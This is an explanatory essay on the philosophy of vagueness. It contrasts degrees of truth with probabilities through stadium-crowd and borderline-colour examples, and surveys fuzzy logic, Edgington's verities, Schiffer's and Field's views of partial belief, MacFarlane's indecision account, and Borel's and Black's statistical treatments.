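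In one column, let A be "The patch is red", which is true to degree 0.5. In the other, let A be "The stadium holds at least 10,000 people", which has probability 0.5.

| Sentence | Degree of truth (patch) | Probability (stadium) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and not A | 0.5 | 0 |
| A or not A | 0.5 | 1 |

The spectator has no idea whether the crowd reaches 10,000, but she is certain that it does not both reach 10,000 and fall short. In fuzzy logic, by contrast, "The patch is red and not red" is as true of a borderline patch as "The patch is red". A fuzzy logician can accept this, since it does not seem to be nonsense to say that such a patch both is and isn't red.

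The rule for "or" is harder to accept. Suppose Jack is on the border between tall and of average height, and each description is true of him to degree 0.5. "Jack is tall or of average height" then also gets 0.5, so the speaker gains nothing by hedging. Now suppose we have never seen Carl, and we have agreed to call men tall from 180 cm and average from 170 cm up to 180 cm. If the probability that he is tall is 0.5 and the probability that he is average is 0.4, the probability that he is one or the other is 0.9. People hedge to say something safer, which works for Carl and seems to work for Jack too. Anyone who can see Jack would agree that he is tall or of average height, because he is clearly not short.

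Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, recount a similar example of Williamson's about a man drifting off to sleep. At some moment "He is awake" and "He is asleep" are true to the same intermediate degree. The fuzzy rules then give that same degree to "He is awake and he is asleep", although being awake excludes being asleep. They also give it to "He is awake or he is asleep", which ought to have a higher degree of truth.

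Replacing the minimum with another truth-functional rule would not help. As with Fine's blob, any such rule must give "awake and asleep" the same value as "awake and awake" when "awake" and "asleep" have the same degree. If both degrees are 0.5, for example, multiplying them gives 0.25 in both cases. Another rule, available in the logic of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with 0 as the lowest possible result. This gives "awake and asleep" the desired value of 0, but it also gives 0 to "awake and awake".

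### How far two sentences overlap

Probabilities behave differently, and the philosopher Dorothy Edgington illustrates why in *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995). Two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lie lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7, and they can't overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter one. If the lengths stand for the probabilities of A and B, the overlap stands for the probability of "A and B", which can be anything from 0.7 to 0.8.

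If A and B each have a probability of 0.5, the probability of "A and B" can be anything from 0 to 0.5. It is 0 for "at least 10,000" and "fewer than 10,000", because they cannot both be true. The minimum rule always gives the largest probability that "A and B" could have, which is the smaller of the two probabilities. This is correct for "at least 10,000" and "at least 9,000", since the first cannot be true without the second. The probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities minus the probability of "A and B", so the maximum rule gives the smallest probability that "A or B" could have.

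Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, in *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* (2001), warn that confusing degrees of truth with degrees of belief has led to a long-lasting misunderstanding about fuzzy sets. They argue that degrees of belief cannot be truth-functional, whereas degrees of truth usually are.

We can see why without assigning numerical probabilities. Suppose a spectator is uncertain whether a crowd has at least 10,000 people. She can still be certain that it has either at least 10,000 or fewer than 10,000, but she is not certain that it has either at least 10,000 or at least 10,000. Both "or" sentences join two claims she is uncertain about, yet she is certain of only the first sentence.

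According to Dubois and Prade, a theory of belief with truth-functional rules at worst collapses into one that allows only the values 0 and 1. The minimum rule, for example, gives "A and not A" the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*, where *x* is the confidence in A. Nobody should have any confidence in a contradiction, so this value should be 0, but it is 0 only when *x* is 0 or 1. If belief worked like this, nobody could be half-confident about the size of a crowd. A theorist who wants contradictions to be wholly false has a similar problem with degrees of truth, and must give up the intermediate degrees, the minimum rule or the rule for "not".

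A degree of truth need not involve any uncertainty. Dubois (2011), in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, defines an agent as uncertain about a proposition if she does not know its truth value. If the truth value of "The patch is red" is 0.5, and she knows that it is, then by this definition she isn't uncertain about it. (Whether she should still be only half-confident that the patch is red is a separate question.)

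### Two bottles in the desert

Bezdek asks the reader to imagine spending a week in the desert without a drink and then finding two bottles. The label on bottle A gives 0.91 as the degree to which its contents belong to the fuzzy set of drinkable liquids. The label on bottle B gives 0.91 as the probability that its contents are drinkable. The reader must choose one to drink from.

Bezdek expects most people to choose A. A membership of 0.91 means that the liquid is fairly similar to a perfectly drinkable one such as pure water. It might be swamp water, but if the label is honest, it would not be hydrochloric acid. A probability of 0.91 means that in a long run of such bottles, about 91% would be drinkable and the rest might be deadly.

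The traveller then looks inside and finds beer in bottle A and hydrochloric acid in bottle B. The membership of A is still 0.91, because the label already described the beer, but the probability for B falls from 0.91 to 0.

Bezdek thinks that many people would switch to B if both labels had read 0.5, because B would give them an even chance of a drinkable liquid, whereas a liquid that belongs to the set only to degree 0.5 is presumably unfit to drink. He adds that this depends entirely on the membership function. A thirsty person therefore needs to know how the labeller drew up the scale before a degree of 0.5, or even 0.91, is of much use. The probability on bottle B can be understood without such a scale, though it doesn't measure how bad the undrinkable liquids are.

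The patch resembles bottle A and the stadium resembles bottle B. Measuring the patch again leaves it red to degree 0.5, but counting the crowd replaces the probability of 0.5 with 0 or 1.

The number in Bezdek's example could still be a probability, even though inspecting the bottle does not change it. Woodall and Davis (1994) replied that probability can be used in a way much closer to Bezdek's use of membership, which weakens his argument for fuzzy sets. For instance, 0.91 could be the probability that a randomly chosen person who knows exactly what is in bottle A would call it drinkable. Looking inside would not change that number either. So we need to specify what a probability is a probability *of*, and several degree theories do so for vague sentences.

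### Weighing the precisifications

Iacona and Iaquinto trace one such theory to the philosophers David Lewis and Hans Kamp. Like a supervaluationist, the theorist considers every way of making a vague word precise, but then asks what share of them make a sentence true. *Kamp (1975): Two Theories about Adjectives*, a page of the linguistics software library Linglib, summarises Kamp's version. In this version, a model leaves some cases undecided and has a set of completions that decide them. A probability measure gives each group of completions a weight.

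Iacona and Iaquinto give each precisification a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The degree of truth of a sentence is the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true. Suppose again that "red" could begin at 46, 49 or 53, with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The patch at 50 is red on the first two cut-offs, so "The patch is red" is true to degree 0.7 and "The patch is not red" to degree 0.3. "Red and not red" gets 0, because it is false on all three. "Red or orange" gets 1, whereas the maximum rule would have given it 0.7.

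Iacona and Iaquinto prove that degrees defined in this way obey the laws of probability. No degree is negative, logical truths have degree 1, and if A and B exclude each other, the degree of "A or B" is the sum of their degrees. So if the man who is falling asleep is either awake or asleep, but not both, on every precisification, "he is awake and asleep" is true to degree 0 and "he is awake or asleep" is true to degree 1.

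For Iacona and Iaquinto, the weights measure how admissible each precisification is, that is, how well it fits what "red" means, rather than the chance that "red" really begins at 46, 49 or 53. If the weights instead measure how reasonable it is to believe that each precisification is admissible, the same formula gives what they call a sentence's credibility, the degree to which one should rationally accept it. An epistemicist can use credibility without believing in degrees of truth. She thinks that one of the cut-offs is correct, so a highly credible sentence can still be completely false.

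Lewis and Kamp also claimed that "David is braver than Saul" means that "David is brave" is truer than "Saul is brave". Williamson objects that if David is braver, "Saul is brave" then cannot be wholly true, so nobody could truly say "Saul is brave, but David is braver". Iacona and Iaquinto answer that one can keep degrees of truth and drop the claim about comparisons. A man of 2 metres is taller than a man of 1.99 metres, but both are tall on every admissible precisification, so it is true to degree 1 that each is tall. A degree of truth therefore does not measure how tall or brave somebody is.

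### Edgington's verities

Edgington also gives vague sentences values that behave like probabilities. She calls them verities and defines them as degrees of closeness to clear truth. As Keefe (2021) explains in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, a sentence and its negation always have verities that add up to 1. To find the verity of "A and B", we multiply A's verity by the conditional verity of B given A, which is the value B would have if we decided to treat A as definitely true.

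In Keefe's example, Tim and Tek are both borderline cases of "tall", and Tim is slightly taller. Suppose the verity of "Tim is tall" is 0.5 and that of "Tek is tall" is 0.48. If we decide to count Tek as tall, we have to count Tim as tall too, so the conditional verity of "Tim is tall" given "Tek is tall" is 1. If we decide to count Tim as tall instead, Tek moves close to the top of the remaining borderline cases, and the verity of "Tek is tall" rises to 0.48 ÷ 0.5 = 0.96.

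| Sentence | Verity | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tek is tall and Tim is tall | 0.48 × 1 = 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Tek is tall and Tim is not | 0.48 × 0 = 0 | 0.48 |
| Tim is tall and Tek is not | 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 | 0.5 |

"Tek is tall and Tim is not" sounds plainly false, since Tim is the taller man, and only its verity reflects that.

The last row of the table explains Edgington's treatment of the sorites paradox. Keefe describes a series of 4,000 men in which the first is 7 feet tall and each of the others is a hundredth of an inch shorter than the man before him. Each pair of neighbours has a premise of the form "It is not the case that this man is tall and the next is not". The verity of the premise falls short of 1 by exactly the drop in the verity of "tall" between the two men. These drops add up to 1 over the series, because "tall" has verity 1 for the first man and 0 for the last. The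 average premise is therefore only about 0.00025 short of 1, but the shortfalls together are just large enough to allow a conclusion with verity 0. By the minimum rule, the same premise would be true only to about degree 0.5 in the middle of the series, which makes it harder to explain why the premise seems true. Fuzzy logicians can avoid this result by stating the premise with "if" and adopting a suitable rule for that word.

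The argument depends on a theorem that Ernest Adams proved in 1966. A sentence's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Someone who is 99% sure of each of two premises must therefore be at least 98% sure of what follows from them. But with a thousand premises of the form "Ticket *n* won't win the lottery", the uncertainties can add up to 1, so one can accept each premise and still be certain that some ticket will win.

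Keefe doubts that vagueness works like this. She compares the sorites with the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes each statement in her book but doesn't believe they are all true, because she expects a mistake somewhere. People who meet the sorites, however, are also convinced by the general premise that anyone a hundredth of an inch shorter than a tall man is tall. Edgington's theory gives this premise verity 0, so near-truth can't explain why people find it convincing. Edgington treats the separate premises as more basic than the general one. Keefe replies that we have never considered most of the separate premises. She argues that we accept any one of them because a hundredth of an inch seems too little to matter, and that this reason directly supports the general premise.

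Her comparison gives a reason to doubt that verities explain the appeal of the sorites. It does not affect the example of Tim and Tek, where a probability-like rule for "and" gives better results than the minimum rule.

Edgington denies that verities are new truth values, but *Verities and truth-values* argues that her argument assumes a particular non-semantic conception of truth. Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington does not say where verities come from or why they should be probabilities. They propose that verities derive from how our concepts relate to one another in a conceptual space, and argue that such verities plausibly have the structure of probabilities.

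### Ten judges

Halpern suggests defining the degree of truth of a sentence in a world as the fraction of agents who consider it true there. If seven out of ten agents count a patch as red by their own standards, "The patch is red" is true to degree 0.7. The other three count it as not red, so "The patch is not red" is true to degree 0.3. In general, if a sentence is true to degree *x*, its negation is true to degree 1 − *x*.

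The degrees of truth of "red" and "small" do not determine the degree of truth of "red and small". Suppose ten agents judge a blob that is a borderline case of both "red" and "small". Agents 1 to 5 count it as red. Five agents count it as small, but these may or may not be the same five, so the number who count it as both can be anywhere from zero to five.

| Agents who count the blob as small | Red | Small | Red and small | Red or small |
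|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The degrees of "red" and "small" are the same in every row, but the degree of "red and small" depends on how many agents accept both. The minimum and maximum rules are correct only when the same five agents accept both.

On Halpern's reading, a degree of truth is the probability that an agent picked at random counts the patch as red, not the probability that the patch is red. Égré mentions a similar proposal by the mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1907 used probabilities to represent how speakers differ in applying vague words.

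Halpern's fraction is the share of agents whose interpretation of a sentence makes it true, which can differ from the share who would call it true in a poll. Suppose ten spectators estimate a stadium crowd of 10,300 people by eye, and five report at least 10,000 while five report fewer. A poll would give 0.5. But all ten interpret "at least 10,000" alike, so the sentence is true under everyone's interpretation, even for the five who deny it, and its degree is 1. Halpern observes that precise propositions always get 0 or 1. If the ten agents know the exact position of the patch and still divide evenly over whether it is red, the poll and the degree are both 0.5, because each report follows the agent's own standard.

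The degree can change even if the patch doesn't, since it also depends on the agents' states. To give each objective state a single degree, Halpern averages the degree over the states the agents might be in, weighted by their probabilities. He expects most degrees to be close to 0 or 1, because people could hardly communicate unless they largely agreed about words like "thin" and "sweet".

### Is "red to degree 0.8" too precise?

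Halpern kept degrees of truth out of his own logic partly because a claim such as "This cup of coffee is sweet to degree 0.8" is precise, whereas intuition suggests that it should be vague. He also asks where such a number would come from, and doubts that replacing one vague proposition with a continuum of precise ones solves the problem. The complaint applies to fuzzy logic, weighted precisifications and verities alike. In a series of patches from red to yellow, for example, there must be a last patch that is red to degree 1, and this sharp line is no easier to believe in than one between red and not red.

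R. M. Sainsbury and Michael Tye have argued that precise mathematical theories of vague language are nearly useless, because their precision eliminates the vagueness they are supposed to describe. Cook (2002), in *Vagueness and mathematical precision*, answers that such a theory is a model rather than a description. Some features of a model represent the thing being modelled, while others are artefacts that make the model easier to work with. Cook regards the exactness of the numbers as an artefact, and works out in detail how to separate the two kinds of feature in Edgington's theory.

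Edgington takes much the same view of numbers for degrees of belief. Few people have a confidence of exactly 0.8 in anything, but we judge that one thing is much more likely than another, or only slightly more. Exact numbers represent people who are like us except that their confidence is precise, and she warns that results are worth having only if they do not depend on small numerical differences.

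By that standard, the exact point where "red" drops below 1 is not a finding about the word, since slightly different weights would move it. But the difference between the two rules for "and" passes Edgington's test. Whether "Tek is tall" has a verity of 0.48 or 0.46, "Tek is tall and Tim is not" has verity 0, while the minimum rule gives it a value close to a half.

The reply is less convincing for the minimum rule. To apply the rule to "The blob is red and small", one has to know whether the blob is red to a greater degree than it is small. If the exact numbers are only artefacts, it is unclear how people's use of the two words could settle this.

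In the stadium case, only the spectator's probability is an idealisation. She may be unable to say whether her confidence is 0.5 or 0.55, but the crowd contains exactly 10,300 people.

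## Should we be unsure about a borderline case in the way we are unsure about a count?

A spectator who cannot tell whether a stadium holds at least 10,000 people may be equally confident that it does and that it does not. Someone who sees a borderline patch in good light may feel an equal pull towards calling it red and calling it not red. We could give both people a credence of 0.5, where credence measures how confident a person is that a sentence is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks this would confuse two attitudes. In *The Things We Mean* (2003), he calls the spectator's kind of attitude standard partial belief and the other kind vagueness-related partial belief.

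Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, explains the difference with a parade of soldiers, each shorter than the one before. As they pass, an onlooker becomes less confident that the men in front of her are tall. She may think them less likely than the earlier men to be over 5 feet 10 inches, but it would be strange to think them less *likely* to be tall. A tape measure would help if she doubts that a man is over 5 feet 10, but she may hesitate over "tall" even when she has all the evidence she could want.

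### Old and bald

Schiffer's main evidence for two kinds of partial belief is that they combine differently under "and". Suppose someone half-believes that one fair coin will land heads, and half-believes the same of another. The tosses are independent, so her credence that both will land heads should be 0.25. Now suppose she knows a man's age and can see every hair on his head, and she half-believes that he is old and half-believes that he is bald. If these were independent probabilities, her credence that he is old and bald should also be 0.25. On Schiffer's view it should be 0.5, because vagueness-related partial beliefs follow the minimum rule of fuzzy logic.

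Wright retells an example of Schiffer's in which somebody plucks out Tom Cruise's hairs one by one, and Cruise gains a little fat with each one. An onlooker has no scales and cannot count the hairs. She is 0.6 confident that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 0.6 confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If these are independent, she should be only 0.36 confident that both are true, so she should reject the combined claim although she leans towards each half. The combined claim is false if she is wrong about either the weight or the hairs. But if she leans hesitantly towards "Tom is fat" and towards "Tom is bald", it does not seem irrational to lean just as far towards "Tom is fat and bald".

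If that is right, it is a problem for epistemicists, who hold that we are missing a fact in all four cases. On their view, the same kind of partial belief should be appropriate throughout, so our confidence in "fat and bald" should drop too. An epistemicist can reply that it should drop, and that people who feel no pressure to lower it have not noticed the risk they are taking. In *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*, Wright imagines a competent speaker called Tim who accepts epistemicism and does lower his confidence in such combinations. Wright thinks that Tim has made a philosophical mistake but understands "bald" perfectly well. So nobody needs Schiffer's special attitude to understand a vague word, even if that attitude is usual and reasonable.

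Schiffer also wanted to use this attitude to define a borderline case. Roughly, a man is a borderline case of "bald" if someone in ideal circumstances could have a vagueness-related partial belief that he is bald, and her concept of baldness would produce that belief. Schiffer includes the condition about the concept because he thinks other kinds of indeterminacy can produce the same attitude. Wright adds that the definition would need some such condition anyway, since a neurological disorder might give someone this attitude to "It will snow tomorrow". But he argues that if the concept produces the attitude, something about the concept explains it, and we should look there for an account of vagueness.

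### When we are also ignorant of the facts

We are often unsure both how many hairs a man has and whether that number would make him bald. Schiffer allows a person to have both kinds of partial belief in the same sentence. He requires that her degrees of both kinds of belief in the sentence and in its negation add up to 1. MacFarlane shows in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* that following Schiffer's rules for "and" can break this requirement.

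John thinks there is a 0.2 chance that Frank has no hairs and a 0.2 chance that he has 5,000. In either case, John would have no doubt about whether Frank is bald. John also thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Frank has 37 hairs, in which case John would believe to degree 0.5 that he is bald, and a 0.3 chance that he has 18, in which case John would believe it to degree 0.8. The degree of John's vagueness-related belief that Frank is bald is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39. He is unsure about Mary's height in a similar way.

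| John's partial belief | Frank is bald | Mary is tall | Frank is bald and Mary is tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, that it is so | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Standard, that it is not | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.44 |
| Vagueness-related, that it is so | 0.39 | 0.26 | the smaller, 0.26 |
| Vagueness-related, that it is not | 0.21 | 0.14 | the larger, 0.21 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

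The 0.03 is missing because John applies the minimum and maximum rules to averages. He could instead apply them separately to each combination of a hair count and a height, then weight each result by that combination's probability. His vagueness-related beliefs in the combined claim and its negation would be 0.307 and 0.193, and the total would be 1.

That repair does not help with MacFarlane's other objection, that the minimum rule causes the same trouble for beliefs as for degrees of truth. If two men are both borderline tall, the rule can require us to believe "The shorter man is tall and the taller man is not" exactly as much as "Both men are tall". MacFarlane still finds it plausible that partial belief has two dimensions, but thinks Schiffer has only hinted at the rules for them.

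### Belief as expected truth value

The philosopher Nicholas Smith uses a single kind of belief for both borderline cases and unknown counts. Keefe (2017) reports his view in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* as "degree of belief is expected truth-value". To work out an expected truth value, we take each way the facts might be, multiply its probability by the sentence's degree of truth in that case, and add up the results.

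Suppose a spectator thinks that a stadium with 10,600 seats holds 9,700, 10,200 or 10,600 people, and wonders whether it is packed.

| Number of people | Probability | Degree of truth of "The stadium is packed" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,700 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 10,200 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 10,600 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Expected truth value | | | 0.73 |

Her degree of belief that the stadium is packed should be 0.73. For "The stadium holds at least 10,000 people", the degrees of truth would be 0, 1 and 1, so the expected truth value would be 0.8, the probability that the sentence is true. Ordinary credence is therefore the special case in which every degree of truth is 0 or 1.

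Suppose that a steward knows there are exactly 10,240 people in another stadium of the same size, and that "The stadium is packed" is true to degree 0.73 of a crowd that large. The steward should also believe the sentence to degree 0.73. But if the spectator counts the people, her belief will change to 0.4, 0.7 or 1, whereas the steward could count them again and still believe it to degree 0.73. The spectator will then know the number, but if it is 9,700 or 10,200, the sentence will still be borderline.

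Smith's formula also works for Frank and Mary. If degrees of truth follow the minimum rule, John's degree of belief that Frank is bald and Mary is tall should be 0.06 + 0.307 = 0.367. But the formula cannot correct a bad rule for degrees of truth, so with the minimum rule it gives the same strange result about the taller and the shorter man. A single number also doesn't show why a person is unsure. To predict whether counting could change her mind, we need the separate probabilities and degrees of truth used to calculate that number.

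### Credences that add up to less than 1

The right credence in a borderline sentence may depend on which theory of its truth we accept. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, Williams compares three positions. A theorist who thinks "The patch is red" is neither true nor false should give it a credence of 0, and one who thinks it is both should give it 1. One who thinks truth comes in degrees should match her credence to the sentence's degree of truth, as Smith does.

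Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, also arrives at 0 in the clearest borderline cases, but he starts from belief. If we know all about Joe's finances and he is a borderline case of "rich", Field thinks it is misguided even to speculate about whether he is rich. Yet Field accepts classical logic, so he also accepts that Joe is either rich or not rich. He reconciles these views by letting the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to less than 1.

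Suppose we know less about Sam's finances. We think the probability is 0.3 that he is definitely rich, 0.2 that he is definitely not rich and 0.5 that he is a borderline case. Field sets our credence in "Sam is rich" at 0.3 and in "Sam is not rich" at 0.2. The remaining 0.5 is the degree to which we treat the question as having no determinate answer. Our credence in "Sam is rich or not rich" is still 1, because that sentence is definitely true in all three cases. We know that Joe is a borderline case, so for him both credences are 0. "The stadium holds at least 10,000 people" has no borderline cases, so our credences in it and its negation add up to 1.

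For a man who we know is borderline old and borderline bald, the proposals give these credences:

| Sentence | Independent probabilities | Schiffer | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is old | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| He is not old | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| He is old and bald | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| He is old or not old | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A total below 1 does not prove that a sentence is vague. A cautious spectator may say only that the probability of at least 10,000 people is between 0.2 and 0.8. Her lowest probabilities for "at least 10,000" and "fewer than 10,000" are then both 0.2, which makes a total of 0.4.

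Field replies that such lowest probabilities can break a law that his credences always obey. Under this law, the credence in "A or B" must be at least the credence in A plus the credence in B, minus the credence in "A and B". Let A be "This fair coin will land heads", and let B be "It will land heads if and only if the stadium holds at least 10,000 people". The spectator gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Her lowest probability for "A and B" is 0.1, so the law requires at least 0.9 for "A or B", but her lowest probability for that is 0.6. Field adds that the spectator may refuse to name an exact probability but would not be misguided if she named one, whereas she would be misguided to name one in Joe's case.

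Field's zero credences fit the feeling that there is nothing to find out about Joe, but they fit less well with the gradual loss of confidence that Schiffer describes. Someone who knows that two patches are both borderline may still lean towards calling the first red and the second orange, but in Field's model, for each patch, her credence that it is red is 0.

### Can anyone bet on a cut-off?

An epistemicist can use bets to argue that some possible cut-offs must have a probability above 0. Imagine a row of 100 patches from red to yellow, and a ticket for each patch that pays £1 if that patch is the last red one. Someone who gives every ticket a credence of 0 should be willing to issue all 100 for free. But if she accepts classical logic, she is certain that one patch is the last red one, and therefore that she will owe £1. To avoid a certain loss, she must set prices that add up to £1.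 People do seem to prefer some tickets to others, since few would choose one for an obviously red patch over one for a patch near the middle.

Wright replies that in a borderline case there is no outcome, and so "nothing to bet on". A turnstile reading would settle a bet on the size of a crowd, but nothing comparable would settle a bet on "red". The epistemicist can imagine an all-knowing referee, but Wright's general objection to epistemicism is that we have no clear conception of what locating the cut-off would be. Field argues that if it made sense to bet on whether Joe is rich, it would also make sense to wonder whether one had won, and he thinks that wondering about this makes no sense.

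Hope and fear give another reason to doubt that we should assign probabilities to cut-offs. If a club receives a bonus for a crowd of 10,000, its treasurer can sensibly hope that the last person through the turnstile was the ten-thousandth. A man who is losing his hair can fear going bald, but he cannot sensibly fear that the hair he lost this morning was the one that made him bald. The epistemicist may answer that the man does not care about the exact cut-off, since one hair makes no difference to how he looks. But if an insurer has promised to pay him once he is bald, he does have a reason to care. Even then, he will hope that the insurer or a court decides to count him as bald, rather than that he has passed the cut-off.

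### Why "I don't know" can be the wrong answer

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, denies that ignorance makes us reluctant to answer questions about borderline cases. He imagines a woman who can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full, and a man who cannot see it. If the man asks whether the glass is at least 65% full, she should say "I don't know". If he asks whether it is pretty full, that answer would mislead him into thinking that she could not see the glass very well. She might instead say "Sort of" or "It's around two-thirds full".

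She has a reason to avoid answering "yes" or "no" to the vague question even though she knows enough about the glass. Either answer would make the man less confident that the glass is between 60% and 70% full, which it is. Dorr illustrates how such a habit could arise with two explorers whose only signals are a hoot for a tree with a lot of fruit and a yelp for a tree with little. If each can see that the other has found a tree, silence becomes useful for the trees in between. An explorer who has counted 65 fruit may therefore stay silent without being ignorant of anything about the tree.

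Dorr's view conflicts with the common belief that nobody can know whether a borderline glass is pretty full:

1. Suppose the woman does not know that the glass is pretty full.
2. On Dorr's view, she is not ignorant of the fact that it is pretty full.
3. To be ignorant of a fact is for it to be a fact and for one not to know it. So the glass is not pretty full.
4. By the same reasoning about "not pretty full", the glass is pretty full, which contradicts line 3.

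Dorr avoids the contradiction by refusing to assert line 1. He thinks it is indeterminate whether the woman knows that the glass is pretty full, just as it is indeterminate whether the glass is pretty full. This is a serious drawback, since most philosophers who have discussed the question find it obvious that she does not know. This drawback does not affect his observation about "I don't know", which an opponent could explain by what the answer suggests about her eyesight.

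### Quandary

Wright describes the state of mind in a borderline case more cautiously. He says that a question puts a person in a quandary if:

- she does not know the answer;
- she does not know any way of finding out;
- she does not know that there is a way of finding out;
- she does not know that it is even possible to know the answer.

The spectator in the stadium is not in a quandary, because she knows that she could count the people. If the crowd went home uncounted years ago, there may be no way left to find out how many there were, but she still knows that someone could have counted them. Someone looking at a borderline patch may not know that anyone could ever have found out whether it is red. Quandaries are not limited to vague words, though, since someone wondering about an unproved mathematical conjecture may also meet all four conditions.

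Wright does not accept that someone who is unsure about a borderline case knows the answer to be unknowable. Schiffer asks us to imagine holding a reddish ball in perfect light, unable to say whether it is red or to think of anything that would help. He concludes that nobody could know whether it is red. Wright thinks this goes too far. If the same experience had led us to judge that the ball was red, we would have thought our present hesitation slightly too cautious, and we do not know that calling the ball red would have been a mistake. He therefore thinks that a competent person may be in a quandary about a borderline case, but may also have an opinion either way.

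### Deciding how to use a word

In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane argues that we lack a decision in a borderline case. (Williams's reply has the same title.) MacFarlane imagines a new worker in an apple-sorting plant, where a grid on the conveyor belt shows her the size of each apple to the millimetre. When her supervisor points to an apple and says "That's a large one", she learns something other than its size. He thinks she adopts a plan to apply "large" to apples of that size and above.

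If the supervisor calls an 84 mm apple large and the worker accepts this, they rule out every plan that would not count it as large. They have still not decided about an 83 mm apple, so the supervisor can later call it medium without contradicting herself. MacFarlane compares this to planning to buy toothpaste without having chosen a brand. Drawing a line between 83 and 84 mm usually seems wrong because people have good reasons to put off such decisions. A college admissions officer, for example, would be unwise to fix an exact minimum score before reading the applications.

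MacFarlane represents a state of mind as a set of pairs, each made up of a way the world might be and a complete plan for where to draw lines. A spectator who is unsure whether a crowd has at least 10,000 people has not settled which world is actual, while someone who knows the exact colour of a patch but is unsure whether to call it "red" has not settled on a plan. This would explain why nobody fears having just crossed the cut-off for "bald", since nobody has decided where it is.

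It also helps to explain how people understand one another. In his lectures *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, MacFarlane (2020) describes a chemist who tells her assistant that some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid. The assistant understands her without knowing whether a 21 cm tube counts as tall. If her meaning depended on an exact cut-off, it is hard to see how the assistant could have grasped it. In *How to Resist Epistemicism*, MacFarlane (2019) argues that nonclassical semantic theories also commit their supporters to unknowable boundaries, so giving up classical semantics is not enough to avoid the problem.

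Plans are easiest to describe where a word guides a definite action. Williams borrows Daniel Elstein's example of a meringue recipe that says to add sugar when the egg whites just form stiff peaks. A cook who asks whether they are *really* just stiff, apart from whether adding sugar now would make good meringues, has missed the point. But Williams doubts that there is any general way of treating things as red, apart from calling them "red", since people who love red things collect them and people who hate them keep away. He adds that a plan for using words can be wrong on moral grounds even in a borderline case, because whether we count an old man as the same person as a young war criminal of sixty years ago may determine whether he goes to prison.

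## When two people disagree, must one of them be wrong?

If there are 9,640 people in a stadium, anyone who says there are at least 10,000 is wrong, however hard the crowd was to count. When Ann calls a reddish-orange patch red and Bob denies it, it is less obvious that either is wrong. The first statistical work on vague words dealt with how many people give each answer and left aside whether any of them are wrong.

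### Counting the answers

Writing about the heap in 1907, Émile Borel thought it ridiculous to say that 2,342 grains of wheat do not make a heap but 2,343 do. He called such questions "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer" (quoted by Égré in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Borel preferred to ask what share of people would say "heap" for each number of grains. That share rises smoothly as the pile grows, so no single grain marks a boundary.

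Égré illustrates the model with "tall". Each judge calls a man tall if his height exceeds a threshold. The thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. About 84% of the thresholds lie below 185 cm, so about 84 judges in 100 will call a man of that height tall.

In *Vagueness* (1937), the philosopher Max Black used a ratio instead of a share. He imagined a museum with a row of objects that changes by barely noticeable steps from a Chippendale chair to a lump of wood. Observers say whether each object is a chair, and the ratio is the number who say yes divided by the number who say no. If 84 say yes and 16 say no, it is 84 ÷ 16 = 5.25. Black defined the "consistency of application" of a word to an object as the value this ratio approaches as the number of observers and judgments grows. A plot of these values along the row gives the word's consistency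 profile, which drops steeply if the word is nearly precise and gently if it is very vague.

Black's definition of a normal observer excluded anyone who claimed to have discovered the point where the chairs end, so he rejected their testimony. This makes his method less neutral than it looks.

He also wanted to build the numbers into logic. If "chair" applies to an object with consistency 5.25, "not a chair" applies to it with consistency 16 ÷ 84, or about 0.19. *An information-based discussion of borderline cases* describes the profiles as anticipating fuzzy sets. The philosopher Carl Hempel (1939), in *Vagueness and Logic*, agreed that we measure a word's vagueness by studying the people who use it, but denied that their varying usage is a reason to revise logic.

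Estimation errors can produce exactly the same figures as varying thresholds. Suppose 100 spectators estimate a crowd's size by eye, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 people.

| Judges who say yes, out of 100 | Black's ratio | "He is tall": his height | "It holds at least 10,000": number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 49 | 190 cm | 11,000 |
| 84 | 5.25 | 185 cm | 10,500 |
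| 50 | 1 | 180 cm | 10,000 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 175 cm | 9,500 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 170 cm | 9,000 |

The first two columns alone don't show whether the judges had different standards or poor eyesight. Borel's mathematics makes the two easy to confuse because he borrowed his bell curve from the theory of measurement errors. Barberousse and Egré (2014), in *Borel on the Heap*, consider the link between this model of imprecision and semantic indeterminacy problematic. A measurement error is a departure from a true value. The crowd has a true size, but Borel used the variation in people's answers to argue that "heap" has no sharp boundary that they could get wrong.

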